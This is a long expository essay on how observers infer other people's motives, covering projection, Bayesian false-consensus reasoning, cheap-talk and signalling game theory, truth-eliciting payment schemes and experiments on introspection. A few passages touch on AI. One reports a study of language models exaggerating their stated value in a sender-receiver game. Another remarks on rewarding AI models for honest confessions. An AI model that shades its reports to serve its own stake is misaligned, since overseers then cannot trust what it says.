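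The shared design need not lead to shared behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish inborn mechanisms from what they produce in different circumstances, and *The Adapted Mind*, a 1992 collection that they edited with Jerome Barkow, places human universals mainly in these mechanisms rather than in cultural behaviour. If they are right, an observer can expect other people to be capable of roughly the same kinds of motive as he is, but he can't conclude that they have the same motive in any particular case.

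Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised several objections. A gene that depends on another gene can spread even when only a fifth of the population has that other gene, as long as it does not harm those who lack it. Selection can preserve a variant that is useful only while it is rare. The same genes can also lead to different personalities in different environments, which Tooby and Cosmides accept. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) adds an argument by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending that small adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects. Most of these objections are compatible with people sharing the same kinds of motive, but they give more reason to expect the strength of each motive to vary between people.

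Scott Alexander's *Generalizing From One Example* (2009) warns against what his former professor David Berman called the typical mind fallacy, the habit of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. Berman's example was a nineteenth-century debate about whether people really see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they do. Francis Galton's survey found that some people had vivid mental images and about 3% had none. Each group had assumed everyone was like them, and those without images had explained away what the others said.

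Galton's survey was about an ability, but Alexander also describes mistakes about motives. As a child he liked to read alone, and other children kept trying to drag him into rough games. He thought they were bullies, because he would only have interrupted someone reading to annoy them. They thought he was shy, because only shyness would have kept them from playing. Years later, as a teacher, he avoided the methods he had hated at school and tried the creative lessons he would have loved. These didn't work, but something close to the old methods did. Alexander chose these stories from his own life because projection failed in them, so they can't show how often it fails. The childhood story does show why such failures are hard to notice, since each side had an explanation that fitted everything the other side did.

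Yudkowsky and Alexander can both be right if people have the same kinds of motive in different strengths, and differences in strength are enough to mislead an observer. Suppose the colleague values the project's success at 5, the credit at 1 and a free weekend at 4, while her teammate values them at 2, 3 and 4. If they would get credit, both would give up the weekend to help, since success and credit together are worth 6 to her and 5 to him. Without the credit, she would still help and he would not. If he assumes that her motives are as strong as his, he will conclude that she is helping for the credit, even though his only mistake is about how much she values success and credit.

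### How much one's own case is worth

Researchers had found that people who would do something give higher estimates of how common it is than people who wouldn't. They named this the false consensus effect and treated it as a bias, since the two groups' estimates couldn't both be right. In *A message from psychologists to economists*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1999) answers that both groups may still be reasoning well, because people can reasonably learn something from a sample of one. Suppose two people want to estimate the share of blue chips in a bag, and one draws a blue chip while the other draws a red one. Their estimates should differ. If one chip should make no difference to an estimate, then neither should the next one, and by the same reasoning 100,000 chips would teach them nothing.

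Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, set out the calculation. Suppose an observer knows nothing about how common a preference is, so every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to him. The share he should expect is 1/2. Then he considers that he has the preference himself. That would be four times as likely in a population where 80% of people have it as in one where 20% do, so he should now give more probability to the high shares and less to the low ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each share *p* by *p* ÷ ½, where ½ was the overall chance that he would turn out to have the preference. If he considers the 101 whole percentages, the probability of 80% rises from 0.0099 to 0.0158, and the probability of 0% falls to nothing. Averaging over all the shares with their new probabilities gives

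*expected share = ∫ p × 2p dp = 2/3*

with the integral running from 0 to 1. He should therefore think it 2/3 likely that another person from the same population shares his preference. Someone without the preference should put the same chance at 1/3. The general formula, when *k* people out of *n* have the preference, is

*expected share = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)*

The estimate is 3/4 after two cases out of two, and 4/5 after three out of three. The first case moves the estimate by 17 percentage points, the second by 8 and the third by 5, so an observer's own case changes his estimate most when he has little other evidence.

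The figure of 2/3 depends on treating every possible share of people with the preference as equally likely at the start. If an observer knew that either everybody has the preference or nobody does, his own case would settle the matter, as it does for the chemist with her copper. If he already knew that exactly half of people have it, he would learn nothing from his own case. The evolutionary argument therefore helps Mill only with traits that nearly everybody or nearly nobody has. The capacity for envy is probably one of these, but willingness to give up a weekend for credit varies from person to person.

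The same reasoning applies to what people expect of each other. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, imagines two tourists who must each choose between two unfamiliar foods. In his model, one food suits most people, and each tourist has an independent chance *p* of preferring it. If *p* is 0.8, a tourist who prefers food A should put the chance that the other does too at 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. He should expect the other tourist to put the chance that he will choose A at only 56% on average. Projection can help a person guess what others think his goals are, but the evidence gets weaker with each step.

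### When one's own case misleads

Dawes's defence works only if the observer counts other people's answers as much as his own. If he has a preference and one randomly chosen coworker doesn't, the formula gives (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 1/2, the estimate he started with. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, call the effect false only when someone gives his own choice more weight than the choice of a randomly selected person from the same population. Suppose the teammate learns that 4 out of 20 randomly chosen coworkers would give up a weekend for credit. From their answers alone, he should estimate the share at 5/22, or 23%. Adding his own willingness raises the estimate only to 6/23, or 26%. In some experiments, people give their own answer far more weight than this.

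Projection also requires the observer to be right about his own motives. His belief that he would do it for the credit is a self-report, and it can be wrong just as anyone else's can. If such beliefs are right 80% of the time, whether they affirm or deny the motive, his own case raises the estimate from 1/2 to 0.60 instead of 0.67. If he works for credit but sincerely believes that he doesn't, projection will lead him to overlook the same motive in her.

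A person who assumes that others share his motives must also be typical of the population that includes the target. Dawes describes research by Hoch in which consumers relied too little on their own answers when predicting the results of a consumer survey. MBA students' answers, however, were negatively related to the consumers' answers, so the students would have done better to predict the opposite of their own. Asking friends may not help, since they tend to come from the same narrow group. Alexander recalls a survey in which about two-thirds of high school students had cheated on tests and about a third had shoplifted. He and everyone he knew were shocked, because none of them had done either or knew anyone who had.

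The teammate has reason to be careful about assuming that his colleague's motives are like his own. She offered to give up her weekend and, as far as anyone knows, he did not. If they had the same opportunity, they already differ in a relevant way, and the motives of other people who volunteered are probably a better guide to hers. An observer usually wonders about someone's motives because she did something he wouldn't have done, and in such cases his own motives are a poor guide.

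### Targets of another kind

Tooby and Cosmides's argument covers members of one species, who draw their genes from a common pool, so it gives no reason to expect the same motives in agents outside that species. They point out that the smell of excrement repels people but attracts dung flies, and that the right mechanism could connect almost anything an animal senses to almost anything it does. Yudkowsky complains about films in which an artificial intelligence is cool and logical until enough stress makes it angry, with a human facial expression. He also observes that natural selection produces complex strategies without any joy or anger.

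In Dawes's terms, an observer who projects his own motives onto another kind of mind has drawn a chip from one bag to guess about a different one. Unless something connects the two bags, his estimate should stay at 1/2. The evolutionary argument therefore doesn't support attributing human motives to an AI system, even one that describes itself in human terms, but it doesn't show that the system lacks them either. Showing that would require evidence about how the system developed or how it works.

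Stuart Armstrong extends the problem to a "non-human Alice" in another instalment of *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Readers had objected that an observer could easily find out whether Alice the poker player wants money or wants Bob by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her, hearing what she confesses to her closest friends, or seeing what she does after a glimpse of Bob's cards. Armstrong agrees that this would work with a human Alice. But another agent could want Bob and still behave in every situation exactly as the money-loving Alice would, even in what she confesses to her friends. People would misread her because they would assume that someone who wants Bob acts as a human who wants Bob would.

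This restates the impossibility theorem, but it also shows which assumptions human observers rely on. Armstrong still hopes that machines could take these assumptions from people, and adds that the same assumptions would then work for every person whose goals they infer. One reader replied that extracting the assumptions from human brains is no easier than extracting the preferences themselves. Armstrong conceded this but thought both were possible.

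Another reader suggested that people probably understand one another by simulation, so the only assumption to extract is that humans are like humans. That would cause some trouble for Armstrong's plan, because people would share the machinery they simulate with, and a machine that works differently could not use that machinery simply by learning a list of rules. Humans would have the same difficulty understanding the non-human Alice, since simulating her would only tell them what a human would want in her place.

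### What joining in can add

In *Interacting Mindreaders*, Butterfill (2012) looks for evidence of goals that depends less on the onlooker being similar to the target. He first describes how an onlooker can infer a goal without knowing anything about the target's beliefs. The onlooker can infer that an outcome is the goal if the action is a good way of reaching it and agents of that type usually want it more than anything else the action would achieve equally well. Butterfill suggests that the onlooker may simply rely on being similar enough to the target to judge what she would find desirable. This method fails when the onlooker can't see what an action is for. For example, someone who has never baked may watch a baker score a loaf with a blade and not realize that she is trying to stop it from cracking.

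An observer who can take part has another way to find out. In Butterfill's example, a parent is struggling to get a twin pram onto a bus. A stranger takes hold of the front wheels, makes eye contact and smiles. The parent can reason as follows:

1. She is about to do something jointly with me.
2. I am not going to change my goal, which is to get the pram onto the bus.
3. So that will be her goal too.

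If the stranger then tips the pram in a way that makes no sense to the parent, he has some reason to think that she is still trying to get it aboard. If he had only watched her, he might have decided that she was trying to take it off. Butterfill calls this inference "your-goal-is-my-goal". The parent already knows his own goal, but an onlooker can use a version of the inference only if he can tell what the parent is trying to do.

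The inference requires the stranger to understand what the parent is trying to do and be willing to help, but she doesn't need to have motives like his. She therefore does much of the work of inferring goals instead of him. The inference goes wrong if she has mistaken his goal, or if she disapproves of it and is joining in to divert him from it.

Like asking, joining in doesn't avoid the theorem, because the parent has to assume that the stranger's smile means cooperation. It also reveals only the stranger's immediate goal. She may be kind, or she may be in a hurry and unable to board until the pram is out of the way. Similarly, if the colleague's teammate works beside her all weekend, he can be fairly sure that she is trying to finish the project, but he may still not know whether she is doing it for the credit.

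## Models of when an agent with something to gain will answer truthfully

The teammate could ask his colleague whether she is after the credit. If she is, she has a reason to deny it. The odds calculation for her answer used an assumed rate at which self-interested helpers claim to be sincere. Game theorists, who study the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, try to derive that rate from what each kind of helper would gain by being believed. They look for an equilibrium, a way of speaking and a way of responding such that neither person could do better by changing theirs alone.

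### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it, it commits nobody to anything, and nobody can check it. Cheap talk works perfectly when nobody would gain by lying. In *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) imagines villagers whose hunt succeeds only if all of them join in. Success is worth 1 to each villager, and each privately knows how much hunting would subtract from that, which may be more than 1. Nobody hunts if they can't talk, but they can all be honest if they first announce whether they are willing and hunt only when everyone says yes. A villager who doesn't intend to hunt gains nothing by saying yes, because the hunt will fail without him.

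Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the two sides' interests partly conflict. Suppose a manager asks the colleague how much she cares about the project. The true answer is a number *t* between 0 and 1, and every value seems equally likely to him. He will give her a share *a* of the control over the project, and he thinks the right share is *t*. She would like *t + b*, so *b* measures the conflict between them. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual share and the one they want:

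*manager's loss = (a − t)²*

*colleague's loss = (a − t − b)²*

Suppose an agent knows the true value *t* but wants the person asking to believe it is *t* + *b*. He knows *b* but not *t*. If he believed whatever number she gave, she would add *b* to the truth. If he learned to subtract *b*, she would add 2*b*, and he would have to subtract more. This would continue without end, so they can settle only on vague answers.

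Suppose *b* is 0.1, and she says only that she cares "a little" or "a lot", switching at some value *x*. When he hears "a little", *t* could be anywhere from 0 to *x*, so he gives her the average, *x*/2. When he hears "a lot", he gives her (1 + *x*)/2. If *t* is exactly *x*, she must be indifferent between the two answers, so the share she wants must lie midway between his two responses:

*x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b*

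With *b* at 0.1, she switches at 0.3, and he responds with either 0.15 or 0.65. If *t* is 0.25, she wants a share of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "a little". She would like to exaggerate slightly, but the only stronger claim would give her far more control than she wants.

Her vague answer still cuts the manager's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031. Her own expected loss falls by the same amount, so she also does better than if he ignored her. "A little" narrows *t* to a range of 0.3, while "a lot" leaves a range of 0.7, so an observer learns more from the answer that works against what the target wants.

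With more than two answers, the same condition has to hold at every boundary, and this makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the length of the lowest interval when there are *N* of them:

*(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) ÷ N*

This length has to be positive, so *N* different messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* at 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so she can use at most two. With *b* at 0.01, she can use seven. Once *b* reaches 0.25, even two messages are impossible and the manager learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof of the main theorem, which still holds.

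Communication can also fail when it could have succeeded. If the manager ignores everything the colleague says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if her words are random, he is right to ignore them. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that this "babbling" equilibrium always exists, even between people who want exactly the same thing.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues review laboratory experiments in which people playing the game reveal more than the model predicts, although they reveal less as the conflict grows. In their own study, they gave the sender's role to eight AI language models, which generally stated the true number plus their bias rather than giving vague answers. On a scale where 1 is full disclosure, the messages of seven of the models scored 0.82 on average when *b* was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. The average leaves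 out the eighth model, which broke the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

Full disclosure was also the better strategy for the sender in that experiment. The receiver was a statistical program that learned each model's habits and corrected for the exaggeration. With full disclosure, the sender's loss was *b*², or about 0.014, while in the two-message equilibrium it would have been about 0.050. The results therefore don't show what these models would do when vagueness is the better strategy.

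### Asking about the conflict itself

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a manager doesn't know how much a colleague cares, but he knows how much more control she wants than he would give her. An observer who asks about an agent's motives is often trying to find out how far the agent's wishes differ from the observer's own.

Suppose a helpful colleague either is sincere or wants the credit, and the manager will put her in charge only if he thinks she is sincere. Both kinds of colleague want to be in charge, so if saying "I just want the project to succeed" made him more confident in her sincerity, both kinds would say it. The statement would then be equally likely from either kind (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it wouldn't change his odds that she is sincere. Sobel gives the general rule that cheap talk conveys nothing if every kind of sender ranks the receiver's possible responses in the same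 order. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a model in which every kind of sender wants the other side to cooperate.

Promises about future conduct can fail for the same reason. Sobel cites an argument by Robert Aumann that players can't rely on talking beforehand to reach the outcome that is best for both. If a player would benefit from the other's cooperation whatever he planned to do, he would promise to cooperate even if he didn't intend to.

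An observer can sometimes learn the goal of an agent who has a reason to lie by offering a choice between things that agents with different goals would want. For example, a manager who is unsure whether a colleague wants a project to succeed or wants credit for it might offer her either an assistant for the project or a mention in the company newsletter. A credit-seeker who asks for the assistant in order to look sincere has to give up the mention. The choice is informative as long as a credit-seeker would value the mention more than looking sincere.

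Comparisons can work in a similar way. Sobel describes research by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender can credibly rank several things even though she couldn't credibly rate any one of them. The colleague might exaggerate how much she cares about each of two projects, but the manager may still be able to believe her about which one she cares about more, because she can't rank one higher without ranking the other lower.

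If a target can prove a fact, an observer may not need to ask such careful questions. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show how well she plays if there is a piano in the room. The best pianist will want to play. The next best will then play too, so that nobody takes her for someone worse, and so on until only the worst have any reason to refuse. But the colleague has no similar way to prove her motive.

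A long relationship can also help. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that when patient people deal with each other repeatedly, the receiver can gain from talk no matter how biased the sender is, because the sender has to consider how the receiver will treat her later. This is a good reason to trust a supplier's delivery dates, which the customer can soon check, but a weaker reason to trust what someone says about her motives, since a lie about those may never be discovered.

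### When lying has a cost

These results assume that lying itself has no downside for the liar, but many people dislike lying, and some lies lead to fines or disgrace. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, cite experiments in which people gave up money to avoid sending untruthful or deceptive messages. These deterrents make answers more informative without making them literally true. In the model of *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, senders still exaggerate, and those at the top of the range all make the same high claim, so the receiver can't tell them apart.

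In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, someone lies if she departs from the message that the language prescribes for her situation, and deceives if she leaves the listener with a false belief. If every job applicant writes "passionate" to mean "fairly interested", they are all lying in this sense, but an employer who knows the custom isn't deceived. A stronger disincentive to lie reduces exaggeration, but it also makes people stick to the prescribed words when those words fit badly, so the listener learns less. A stronger disincentive to deceive has the opposite effects. The distinction matters for questions about motives because ordinary words often describe motives poorly.

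In their model, even a tiny disincentive to lie lets the listener learn almost everything, but the speaker loses a lot. Suppose she gains 1 for each unit by which she raises his estimate, and exaggerating by *d* units reduces her payoff by ½ × 0.01 × *d*². If he raises his estimate by about one unit for each unit she claims, she will exaggerate by 100 units. He expects this and subtracts 100, so she loses 50 and gains nothing. Bertomeu and Cheynel think the speaker would probably refuse to talk if she could.

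The result also requires the listener to know what the speaker gains from being believed, because otherwise he can't tell how much to subtract from her claim. Bertomeu and Cheynel consider a listener who doesn't know this in an extension, which is closer to the position of someone who asks about motives. There, a higher cost of lying can increase communication because it limits how much the speaker's hidden incentive affects her message.

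### Costly signals

An observer can also look for an act that would cost an insincere target more than a sincere one. Spence developed this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) for employers who can't see how productive applicants are. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the others are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to applicants with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. Education separates the two groups if *y\** is between 1 and 2, because 2 − *y\** is then less than 1, so the less productive won't get *y\** units, while 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so the more productive will.

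The same method can reveal a motive if the motive affects how burdensome an act is. Suppose the manager will trust the colleague with the next project if she works a certain number of weekends without credit. His trust is worth 8 to her whatever her motive. Each uncredited weekend is a loss of 4 to a credit-seeker but only 2 to a sincere helper, because she likes to see the project advance.

| Weekends required | Sincere helper's net gain | Credit-seeker's net gain | Who does it |
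|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Both |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | Only the sincere helper |
| 5 | −2 | −12 | Neither |

The manager learns the helper's motive if he asks for three weekends, but not if he asks for one or five. To choose the right number, he needs to know roughly how much each kind of helper minds giving up a weekend.

Signals that everyone sends can persist for a long time. Spence considers an employer who assumes that anyone without education is unproductive and pays everyone else the average wage. If half the applicants are productive, that wage is 1.5, and every applicant will get the education as long as the required level, *y\**, is below 0.5. The employer then learns nothing from an applicant's education, and since nobody goes without it, he can't find out that his assumption was wrong. Weekend work can become the same kind of signal in an office where everyone volunteers because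 refusing would look selfish.

Even a signal that works can leave everyone worse off. If, as before, half of Spence's applicants are productive, an employer who couldn't tell them apart would pay them all 1.5. When education separates them, the productive ones earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so they keep less than 1.5. The others earn only 1.

Spence's condition is harder to meet for motives than for productivity, because a motive can also change how much someone wants to be believed. If leading the next project brings publicity, the manager's trust might be worth 20 to a credit-seeker instead of 8. She would then work up to five anonymous weekends, while a sincere helper would stop at four, so the manager could not identify the sincere helper by any number of weekends. The signal works only if being trusted is worth more, relative to the burden of a weekend, to sincere helpers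 than to credit-seekers.

### Paying for the truth

Some methods reward a target for answering truthfully. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, introduced one for finding out what something is worth to a person. The manager could use it to measure how much the colleague values the credit:

1. He asks for the lowest payment she would accept to have her name left off the report.
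2. He draws a price at random between 0 and 10 dollars.
3. If the price is at least as high as her figure, he pays her that price and leaves her name off. Otherwise her name stays on and she gets no money.

Suppose the credit is worth 6 dollars to her. If she says 8 and the price is 7, she misses a sale that would have left her a dollar better off. If she says 4 and the price is 5, she gives up something worth 6 dollars for 5. Her figure affects whether she sells but not the price, so she can't do better than giving her true value.

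The manager must be able to pay her and to control whether her name appears. He also can't expect much precision, because small misstatements cost her little. If every price is equally likely, an error of *d* dollars costs her *d*²/20 dollars on average, so a 2-dollar error costs 20 cents. And if she has no settled value, like many of the casino players, the procedure can't give her one.

Many questions about opinions and habits don't involve anything that an observer could buy. For these, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004, which Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, describe as a way of scoring multiple-choice surveys. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. Her answer then earns

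*ln(share of people who gave it ÷ average predicted share)*

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean. If 40% of people give an answer and the average prediction was 25%, everyone who gave it earns ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = ln(1.6), or 0.47. If only 20% had given it, they would each have lost 0.22. Respondents also earn a score for their predictions,

*Σ xₖ ln(yₖ ÷ xₖ)*

where *xₖ* is the actual share for answer *k* and *yₖ* is the respondent's prediction. This is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

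The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. A respondent should expect this to be true of her honest answer, because people who share it have reason to think it common and everyone else has reason to think it rare. Suppose everyone else in a large survey answers truthfully and makes the earlier sample-of-one estimates (2/3 for people with a preference, 1/3 for people without it). A person with the preference should expect to earn about 0.14 by admitting to it and to lose about 0.63 by denying it.

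The Bayesian truth serum requires respondents to start with the same beliefs about how common each answer might be, although the organiser doesn't have to know those beliefs. There must be enough respondents that one person's answer barely changes the percentage giving each answer. Respondents also have to care about their score and expect the others to be honest. If everyone gives the same polite answer and predicts that everyone else will, they all score ln(1), or 0, and the organiser can't tell that they lied. Weaver and Prelec tested the method in several studies, mainly with questions about what people recognised, which are probably easier to answer truthfully than questions about motives.

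### A single target with a large stake

The colleague meets few of these conditions. She is one person, so there are no shares from which to calculate a truth-serum score. Even if the manager also surveyed hundreds of volunteers and paid everyone 10 dollars a point, honesty would be worth about 7.70 dollars to the colleague on the figures above, far less than a promotion that depends on looking sincere.

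The pricing procedure has the same weakness. If the credit is worth 6 dollars to the colleague, claiming that it is worth nothing to her costs her 1.80 dollars on average. She will lie if looking selfless is worth more to her than that. The manager could raise the payments, but they would have to outweigh everything else that depends on her answer. He also can't reward honesty directly, since he doesn't know which answer is honest and people are poor at spotting lies. Developers who reward AI models for honest confessions face a version of this problem.

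Reducing the stake is usually easier. The manager could decide who will lead the next project before he asks, and tell the colleague that the decision has been made. This removes one reason to lie, though she may still care what he thinks of her. An outsider could also survey many volunteers anonymously, with or without truth-serum scores. That might show what proportion of them want the credit, and the manager could use the proportion as his starting odds for the colleague, though he still wouldn't know which kind of volunteer she is.

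Nor does a reward for honesty help if the colleague is sincerely wrong about her own motive.

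## Experiments on how well people know their own motives

To find out how often people are sincerely wrong about themselves, a researcher needs an independent record of what their self-reports describe. One way to get it is to change a single detail of a situation for some participants but not others. If the two groups then behave differently, the detail caused the difference, and the researcher can ask participants whether they think it affected them.

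### Stockings and detergents

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used experiments to argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In the best-known one, they pretended to be running a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

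In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked about the word pairs specifically, about a third said the words had probably affected them. These reports weren't very reliable either. For some answers, nobody reported an effect, and for others, the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the cue could have influenced.

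The figures don't show that any particular student was wrong. If 10% of people say "Tide" without the cue and 20% say it with the cue, then about half of those who say it with the cue would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may be the correct explanation for them.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behavior by applying the same theories about causes as everyone around them. If a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, they suspect that he asked himself why people generally enjoy parties and quickly checked that nobody he strongly disliked was at this one, without looking into his own mind at all. His explanation may well be right, because the usual causes are often the real ones. On this view, confabulation and correct explanation come from the same process, and a person can't feel the difference between them.

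### Comparing people with observers

If people explain themselves with shared theories, someone who wasn't involved should be able to explain them equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers, who never saw the file, said how facts like these would affect their own judgements. The correlations were as follows:

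| Judgement | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everybody knows that good grades count, and the observers' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report shows she is aware of what influenced her only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

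A test of privileged access compares a person's explanation of her own choice with an observer's. She can use her general knowledge of people, her memory of what she did, and perhaps some direct knowledge of what went on in her mind. An observer who has seen the same behaviour has the same kinds of information except the direct knowledge. If her explanation is more accurate than his, she must know something that he doesn't.

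A tie between a person and an observer is harder to interpret. The person might have direct knowledge and not use it, or the observer might reach the same answer by another route. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* similarly objects to treating the resemblance between their answers as evidence that people lack access to their own cognitive processes.

Comparing averages can also hide how well readers know their own motives. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader knew which way it had affected her. Their average report and the true average effect would both be zero, so an observer who guessed zero would look as accurate as they were. Nisbett and Bellows had to compare averages because each reader saw only one version of the file, and there was no way to tell how she would have judged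 another.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

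People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. The researchers later told everyone about the trick and let those who thought they had noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Even counting these, people detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Before revealing the trick, they described such an experiment to people who had missed every swap, and 84% said they would have noticed.

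Some of the explanations could not have been true. A person might choose a blonde woman, receive the photograph of a dark-haired woman instead, and say they had chosen her for her dark hair. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they now held. So people sometimes still gave their real reasons after the swap. Most explanations, such as that the woman had a nice face, were too general to classify with certainty because they could have applied to either woman.

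Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in how confident, detailed or emotional they were. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) collected 480 more explanations from 80 people. They removed detected swaps and unusable recordings, then used word counts and statistical analysis of meaning to compare the remaining 391. They found very few differences between explanations that followed a swap and those that didn't. One participant said that a woman she had actually rejected looked very kind and resembled a good friend. Hall and colleagues (2010) found the same effect with tastes and smells. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

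These experiments show that ordinary people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, though not that they usually do. Someone who has just been handed a photograph has no reason to suspect a trick, and will naturally look at the photograph to answer a question about it. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. The more useful lesson is that an observer can't tell a true explanation from an invented one by how confident or detailed it is, which means that these signs have a likelihood ratio of about 1 in Bayes' rule.

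### Replies to the sceptics

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report what they were paying attention to if asked about it soon enough. Many of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson relied on had asked about something else. In one, people swallowed a dummy pill that the experimenter said would cause palpitations and trembling, then took a series of electric shocks, which have the same effects. They accepted four times as much current as people who could not attribute these symptoms to a pill. The experimenter then told them that they had taken more than average and asked why they thought that was. Only 3 of 12 said that they had attributed their symptoms to the pill.

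Ericsson and Simon point out that anyone can answer such a question by speculating, without trying to remember anything. The participants also could not remember why they differed from another group, because they had never compared themselves with it. Better questions produce very different results. In one card-sorting experiment, people stated their rule before placing each card, and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. That is a favourable case, since the rule was simple and already in mind.

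Ericsson and Simon's account also explains some of the failures. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, he casually set a cord moving, and most then solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped them. But according to Ericsson and Simon, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the cord. The others said the idea had come all at once, so they would have had little to report.

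In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) object that position itself may not have influenced the people choosing stockings. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the best so far and switches to the new one unless it is worse. If all four pairs are identical, she will end up with the one on the far right. She would be right to say that she was comparing quality and to deny that she cared about position, but wrong to think that her pair was better. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what we should expect introspection to reveal.

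Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They also conceded that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people who named a different influence might have named a more important one. Wilson later gave up the strongest version of the claim. In his book *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious, and have to infer them only when they are not. In *Self-Knowledge* (2004), he and Elizabeth Dunn wrote that people lack "full access" to their mental processes, a much weaker claim than "little or no" access.

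### Choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, established a separate ground truth for each person. Their five studies had 1,144 participants, in samples matching the US population in age, race and gender. In three studies, people made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine attributes. Two of these used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. The other used real films, and people had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

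The researchers then used the choices to estimate how much each attribute had really counted. The basic model gives each option a value:

*value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉*

Each *x* is the option's score on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.70 to her, while one that scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.48, so she chooses the larger home.

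Many people use shortcuts instead. They may go by a single attribute, count every attribute they care about equally, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Someone who counted size and kitchen equally would score the same two homes at 1.0 and 1.3, and take the one with the better kitchen. A computer can use differences like this over 100 choices to estimate each person's weights and shortcuts. Only 40% of people used the basic model. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

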